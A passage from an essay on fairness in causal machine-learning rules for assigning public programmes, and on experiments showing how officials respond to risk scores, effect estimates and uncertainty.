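The Swiss researchers aimed for action fairness, which concerns who gets which treatment. Their version is demographic parity applied to programmes: each group must have the same share of its members in each one. Outcome fairness concerns who ends up how, and in its simplest form requires the same average result for each group:

E[Y(D) | A = a] = E[Y(D) | A = a′]

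D is the assigned programme and A is the sensitive attribute.

The two requirements can conflict even if every estimate is correct. Suppose 100 recent migrants and 100 locals are looking for work, and there are 100 training places. Without training, the migrants would work an average of 8 of the next 30 months, and the locals 12. Training would raise these averages to 14 and 16, a gain of 6 months for migrants and 4 for locals.

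| Aim of the rule | Places for migrants / locals | Total months gained | Average months in work, migrants / locals | Value judgement it builds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most employment | 100 / 0 | 600 | 14 / 12 | A month of work counts the same whoever gets it |
| Action fairness | 50 / 50 | 500 | 11 / 14 | Groups have equal claims to places, whatever they gain |
| Outcome fairness | 80 / 20 | 560 | 12.8 / 12.8 | Closing the gap is worth some loss of total employment |

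Requiring assignments to be independent of migration status blocks the rule that favours migrants because they gain more from training. This results in 100 fewer months of work and leaves migrants three months behind locals. Someone who wanted to protect migrants from discrimination might choose this requirement without realising that it takes half the places away from them. A rule that put people with the worst prospects first would also give migrants all the places, but because their prospects are worse, so it would still do so if locals gained more.

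Once a rule assigns people, formal fairness criteria can reveal that it excludes a group, even if no official intended it to. But as the example shows, different criteria can have opposite effects on the group a government wants to protect. Rehill and Biddle's definition therefore still applies, but to the official who chooses the rule. That official needs to see what each option would do for each group. The Swiss comparison of rules reports average employment and the association with sex and nationality, but not employment for each group. It would be more useful to an official who cared about equal access than to one who cared about equal results.

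*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when a rule can satisfy both kinds of fairness. Its main version of action fairness, unlike the Swiss one, requires people who differ only in their group to have the same chance of treatment. The adjusted Swiss tree violates this requirement because it sets different earnings thresholds for Swiss men and foreign women. Two governments could therefore both promise action fairness and adopt incompatible rules.

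For people with the same other characteristics, let g₁ be the gap in average outcomes between the groups if everyone is treated, and g₀ the gap if nobody is. If a rule treats both groups with the same probability p, the remaining gap is

p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀

This can be zero only if one of the gaps is zero or the gaps have opposite signs, so that each group does better in one of the two situations. Suppose the migrants and locals in the training example are otherwise alike. Locals are ahead by four months without training and by two with it, so equal treatment leaves locals at least two months ahead. If training instead put migrants two months ahead, giving it to two thirds of each group would close the gap.

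A smaller gap is not always an improvement. In one of Bian and colleagues' examples, one group starts a point ahead of another. Treatment raises the trailing group's outcome by 0.4 points but lowers the leading group's by 0.1. A rule that treats the 60% of people with a certain characteristic, whatever their group, leaves an average gap of 0.70. Treating the rest of the leading group as well reduces the gap to 0.66, but only by making those people worse off. Bian and colleagues' proposed method would accept both rules as compromises between the two kinds of fairness, then choose the one with the better average outcome. Here that is the first rule, which avoids the extra harm.

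They also used the method on 335 North American students who had applied for an entrepreneurship programme. With unlimited places, the best rule was to admit everyone, which is perfectly action-fair. A conflict arose only when they limited admissions to the original 179 places. The rule that most increased the share working in start-ups, to an estimated 23%, then treated men and women with similar records very differently. A competing method that enforced action fairness removed the difference in admissions and also reduced the gap in outcomes, but the share fell to 15%. Here the two kinds of fairness were compatible, and the conflict was between fairness and the total benefit.

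### Targeting and universal provision

Somebody has to choose who gets a place when places are scarce, but Rehill and Biddle's worry about narrower eligibility concerns programmes that could stay open to all. Someone who sees a chart showing that one half of jobseekers gains three times as much as the other may ask why the government pays for both.

The chart omits several drawbacks of restricting the programme. Staff have to check who qualifies. Some eligible people may stay away because they feel ashamed to join a course for people with poor prospects, and employers may hold attendance against those who complete it. Voters who can no longer use the programme may be less willing to pay for it. The original evaluation could not have measured these effects if the programme was open to everyone at the time.

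Suppose 1,000 people want a course that costs €2,000 a place. Half would gain three months of work and half one month. In the last column, checking eligibility costs €200 per applicant and a fifth of eligible people do not apply.

| | Open to all | Targeted, according to the effect estimates | Targeted, with checks and stigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Months of work gained | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
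| Total cost | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| Cost per month gained | €1,000 | €667 | €833 |

Checks and stigma halve what targeting saves per month of work gained, but targeting is still cheaper. If the employment service keeps the other €1 million and spends it equally well, jobseekers as a whole are better off. If public support weakens and parliament takes the money back, they lose 800 months of work. An official choosing between the two designs has to judge which outcome is more likely, which a causal forest can't predict.

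An evaluator could measure some of these drawbacks by randomly assigning employment offices to open or restricted eligibility. The trial would show how many people stayed away and how much the checks cost, but it would probably be too short to detect a change in public support.

The usual reply is that withholding the estimates also does harm. In Flanders, orientation training reduced the average participant's time in work by 1.4 months over the period studied. An analyst who withheld this result to protect open access would let the employment service keep sending people to a course that delays their return to work. The analyst would also be making the value judgement that Rehill and Biddle reserve for the official. Such a finding also gives people who gain little from a programme grounds to ask for something better.

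This reply seems stronger than the case for silence, particularly because effect estimates can also support universal provision. In Switzerland, the best tree added only about a day of work per person compared with giving everyone a computer course, which would hardly justify the trouble of sorting people. In the entrepreneurship data, admitting everyone was the best rule when places were unlimited. Officials would see such results more often if analysts always included treating everyone alike among the rules they compared. They could then weigh the estimated gain from targeting against its drawbacks.

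### Rules in use

The Flemish and Swiss rules are simulations, and there is no sign that an employment service has used either. Cockx and colleagues report that the Flemish service was very willing to use causal machine learning in future evaluations and assignments.

Employment services more often use models that predict who will stay unemployed rather than who would gain from a programme. Junquera and Kern (2024) examined one such procedure in Catalonia, which uses fixed rules. Austria quickly dropped a pilot profiling algorithm after strong public criticism over unequal treatment by sex and nationality.

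Flanders uses risk scores to help assign people to job-search counselling. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compares selection by algorithm with selection by counsellors and by jobseekers themselves. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people studied, and counsellors appeared to have valuable information of their own. Replacing the counsellors with a rule would lose that information, unless someone first found a way to record it.

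## Experiments on how officials use evidence and algorithmic advice

A caseworker or minister who makes the final decision can misread a good model, ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers have measured these responses in experiments, some using predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and others using evidence about the effects of programmes.

Rehill and Biddle expect two connected problems with causal models. The first is automation bias, which they say arises because people who poorly understand how a tool works have false confidence in it. The second is a responsibility gap between what an automated system does and what anyone could reasonably know about its behaviour. People usually raise this idea when they ask who is accountable after something has gone wrong. Rehill and Biddle apply it earlier, to an official who cannot follow a causal forest and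 so can criticise its estimates only up to a point before having to accept them.

### Risk scores and the weight given to risk

An official might also understand a model's output correctly but change their priorities after seeing it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested for this with 2,140 members of the American public. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial, which involves weighing the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. The others decided on government loans for home improvements, which involves weighing the risk of default against the aim of helping poorer households.

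If people who see a risk score detain more defendants, they may believe that the defendants are more dangerous, or they may tolerate less danger than before. Earlier experiments with 83 law students and 340 judges could not separate these explanations. Green and Chen therefore showed the score to a random half of the participants in each setting. Within each half, three quarters made decisions and one quarter only estimated risks. The researchers used these estimates as a stand-in for the risk that the deciders perceived, because asking the deciders about risk would itself have drawn their attention to it. They then fitted

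log odds of refusal = a + b × perceived risk

where a refusal is a detention or a rejected loan. If the score only improved people's estimates of risk, a and b would be the same with and without it, but they were not. The table gives the chance of refusal that follows from the fitted figures.

| Decision | Perceived risk | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain before trial | 30% | 28% | 22% |
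| Detain before trial | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Reject loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |
| Reject loan | 50% | 24% | 46% |

In the detention cases, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. In the loan cases, it made them stricter at every level of risk.

The loan score lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In the loan simulations, this alone would have cut rejections from 22% to 15%, but people also became stricter about risk, which left rejections at 23%. In the detention simulations, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention for both Black and white defendants. The reduction was larger for white defendants, so the gap between the two groups widened from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

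Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

The loan result has another possible explanation. The people who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, whereas the deciders received a flat payment and may have given the score less attention. If so, the deciders still thought the applicants fairly risky, and they seemed to become stricter partly because they neglected the score. Green and Chen could not check this directly because they did not measure what the deciders believed.

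If the result holds for officials, it is a problem for Rehill and Biddle's definition, which takes the decision-maker's value judgement as given. Suppose a loan officer wants to help poor households, but becomes twice as strict after seeing the score, without noticing. The score is accurate information, but it has also changed the judgement it was meant to help the officer apply. The earlier judgement seems the better standard, since the officer never chose to abandon it. A department could protect that judgement by asking officials to record how they would weigh risk against access before they see any scores, then comparing their decisions with those answers.

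### Deference and selective use

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whom Rehill and Biddle cite on automation bias, tested for this bias in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias.

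A second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. They suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which had partly involved an algorithm.

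*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust, so officials who doubt a causal forest may still doubt it after seeing its estimates explained. Officials also follow advice selectively outside experiments. Green and Chen cite evaluations of American courts in which judges disproportionately overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept detention rates much higher than expected.

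Officials can introduce bias by checking a model's findings selectively, even when the model's errors are balanced. Suppose a model produces 100 findings about how much minorities gain from various programmes. Ten of them wrongly report a small gain and ten wrongly report a large one. An official who expects minorities to gain little, and who rechecks only surprising findings, will catch the errors that report a large gain and miss those that report a small one. All the remaining errors then understate what minorities gain. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the official's checking.

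These studies of algorithmic advice all predate 2025 and used single scores or short recommendations. Their results may not apply to language models, which can answer an official's questions and argue for a conclusion.

### How officials value a programme's impact

The remaining experiments concern evidence about the effects of programmes, the kind a causal model supplies. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal government employees whose work involved evidence about programmes. They read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost, from under $1,000 to $1 billion, at which each programme would be worth funding.

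The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed a final outcome or only a step towards one. They combined these into years of benefit:

impact = people reached × effect on the final outcome × years the effect lasts

For example, a health campaign might reach 1 million people and persuade 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a community group. If 1% of those who click join for a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years. Some employees saw a version of a programme with up to 1,000 times the impact of the version others saw.

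Toma and Bell measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an official's valuation for each 1% change in impact. They then tried two ways of making the comparison easier. One was to show two versions of the same programme side by side. The other was an "impact calculator" that showed the yearly cost per person helped next to each possible total cost. Officials could have worked out this figure themselves, so the calculator gave them no new information.

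| Presentation | Elasticity | Change in valuation if impact rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |
| Valuation proportional to impact | 1.00 | 10 times |

At least part of the officials' weak response to impact came from the difficulty of the task, because their preferences would not change with the layout of a page. Officials need not value programmes in strict proportion to impact, since they may see value in launching any programme or care more about who benefits than how many do. Both aids worked mainly by lowering valuations of the weakest programmes.

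Officials responded least to the type of outcome and the number of people reached. When they assessed one programme at a time, reaching ten times as many people raised their valuation by only about 70%. An official with this habit would judge a reform that fails 2,000 people to be much less than ten times as bad as one that fails 200.

The improvement did not last when officials who had used one of the aids later judged a programme without it, so a department can't rely on a single demonstration and would have to build the comparison into every report. In a parallel experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21 without the aids, and using both added 0.39, which suggests that they address partly different difficulties.

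### Updating on estimates and margins of error

The federal officials saw exact effects, but real evaluations come with margins of error. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how people combine a new estimate with what they already believe. Participants included government officials, development agency staff, and researchers. Most were attending workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey.

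Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme. They then saw results with randomly varied estimates and confidence intervals, and spread the probabilities again. The researchers compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

new belief = old belief + k × (study's estimate − old belief)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study's estimate)

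Suppose an official expects a reminder to raise vaccination by 3 points among both the majority and a small minority, with a standard deviation of 2. A study then estimates a gain of 6 points for each group, with a standard error of 1 for the majority and 4 for the minority. For the majority, the weight k on the study's estimate is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the official should expect a gain of 5.4 points. For the minority, k is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the official should expect 3.6 points. Someone who used 0.5 for both would give the majority's estimate too little weight and the minority's too much, and would expect 4.5 points for each group.

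Vivalt and Coville found a tendency of this kind, which they call variance neglect. They also found that people changed their expectations more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Together, these tendencies could lead participants to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with 95% ranges that were 31% too narrow. Over time, such people would come to favour heavily studied programmes even if the studies disagreed, because good results would influence them more than bad ones.

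Government officials, agency staff and researchers did not differ significantly in either habit, so expertise does not seem to protect against these errors. The officials did start out expecting larger effects and feeling more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

People took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Adding the range that contains the middle half of the likely values also made them respond more to new information. An evaluator could therefore report, alongside the interval, that an estimate for a minority is based on 133 women. But sample size can mislead when the data are clustered, as they were in Haryana's villages.

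### What local officials respond to

The most recent of these experiments tested whether such details affect a recommendation when officials have to weigh them against many others. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties in November 2025. Most were managers or front-line staff, and only 2.5% held elected office. Each saw four tables that compared two imaginary programmes on 15 points, such as cost, political support and evaluation method, and chose which programme, if any, to recommend. The researchers varied every point at random, so they could estimate how much each one affected the recommendations.

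| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (not significant) |

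Officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group. They also rated the evidence for programmes with large effects as more trustworthy, even when it was otherwise the same. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It is particularly risky for small groups, because chance produces the most extreme estimates there. For example, a very large gain among 20 people could look more attractive and more credible than a modest gain among 5,000.

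The choice of units affected recommendations more than the quality of the evidence did. In one scenario, a city has an eviction rate of 6%, and the standard deviation across cities is 3 percentage points. A fall to 4.5% can be described as 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Describing large effects as percentage changes raised the chance of a recommendation by more than 10 percentage points compared with using either percentage points or standard deviations.

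The choice between reporting percentage points and percentage changes can distort comparisons between groups. If reminders raise vaccination from 10% to 15% in a minority and from 50% to 55% in the majority, both groups gain 5 percentage points. But the percentage changes are 50% and 10%, which makes the reminders seem five times as effective for the minority. Both descriptions are accurate, but an analyst who reports only one may unintentionally steer the official's choice between the groups.

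Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and 71.5% of those who did were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Participants compared short tables in a survey, without colleagues to challenge them or months to study a programme. Some of these habits may be weaker when decisions involve real money.

*How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports experiments on real decisions by local policymakers in Brazil, run with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities. One experiment measured what policymakers would pay to learn research findings. The second gave mayors evidence that tax reminder letters were effective, and templates for them. Toma and Bell conclude from this work that access to evaluations can affect which policies governments adopt, though they consider the effects modest.

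### What presentation cannot repair

A display that helps one official may mislead another with different values. The impact calculator, for example, counts every person-year equally. Suppose two programmes each cost $1 million. One gives the majority 1,000 person-years of benefit and the other gives a poorer minority 700. The calculator shows $1,000 per person-year for the first and about $1,430 for the second. An official who gives the minority a welfare weight of 2 would count the second programme's benefit as 1,400 person-years, at about $710 each, and so prefer it. The calculator could include the weight, but only if the official has stated it.

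Putting results side by side could also make officials respond more strongly to noise. The officials in Toma and Bell's study saw true differences, so responding more strongly was an improvement, but many differences in a chart of group effects are noise. Evaluators who compare groups this way therefore need to show how uncertain the difference is, as well as the two estimates.

Better presentation also cannot supply information that an evaluation never collected or reported. Spohn and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to code 15,995 policy research documents. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave the programme's cost and fewer than 2% reported a replication. The coding may contain errors, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large. An official who wants to know whether a result held up elsewhere will usually have to look beyond the original evaluation.

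Correcting selective doubt requires a change in procedure. A department could have someone else check a random sample of findings, including those that everyone expected. It could also ask officials, before they see the estimates, to state what result would change their minds. Either step would make it harder for officials to accept weak evidence just because it confirms a stereotype.

### Whether effect estimates lead officials to restrict programmes

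Rehill and Biddle worried that effect estimates would lead officials towards narrower eligibility, but this had not been tested as of 2023. They based their concern on research showing that people let predictive models frame their decisions. They also noted that some researchers had used causal forests to propose withholding "nudges", such as reminders, from people with low estimated effects, even though the nudge might still help them a little. Because this example concerns how analysts use the estimates, it doesn't show how officials respond to them.

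The later experiments did not test how officials use evidence to decide who should be eligible for a programme. Toma and Bell varied a programme's total impact, and Vivalt and Coville varied estimates of its effect. Spohn and colleagues came closer, with tables that could include a line on whether a programme worked better, worse or equally well for a vulnerable group, such as Black participants or people with previous evictions. This information influenced recommendations less than a third as much as the size of the main effect did, so it changed the chance of a recommendation by no more than about nine percentage points. But participants could only recommend a programme or not, and could not restrict it to the people who gained most or redesign it for those who gained least.

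It has been hard to study how officials respond to such models, partly because few officials have had them. When Rehill and Biddle wrote about transparency, they knew of only one government use of causal machine learning, a study of student wellbeing and later academic results in the Australian Capital Territory. Researchers could now also observe officials reading the group effects from the Canadian evaluations of job training.

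In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could describe to officials a training course that has the same true effect on everyone. Half of the officials would see only the average effect, and the other half would also see a chart of estimated individual effects, which would vary by chance. Each official would then choose whether to keep the course open to all or restrict it. If 20% of the first half and 35% of the second chose to restrict it, a study with about 135 officials in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spohn and colleagues recruited more than six times that many in total.

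A third group could see the chart along with a test showing no reliable evidence that the effects vary. If these officials restricted the course no more often than those who saw only the average, evaluators would know how to prevent the mistake. The researchers would also need a version in which the effects do differ, to check that the warning doesn't make officials ignore real differences and overlook groups the programme fails to help.
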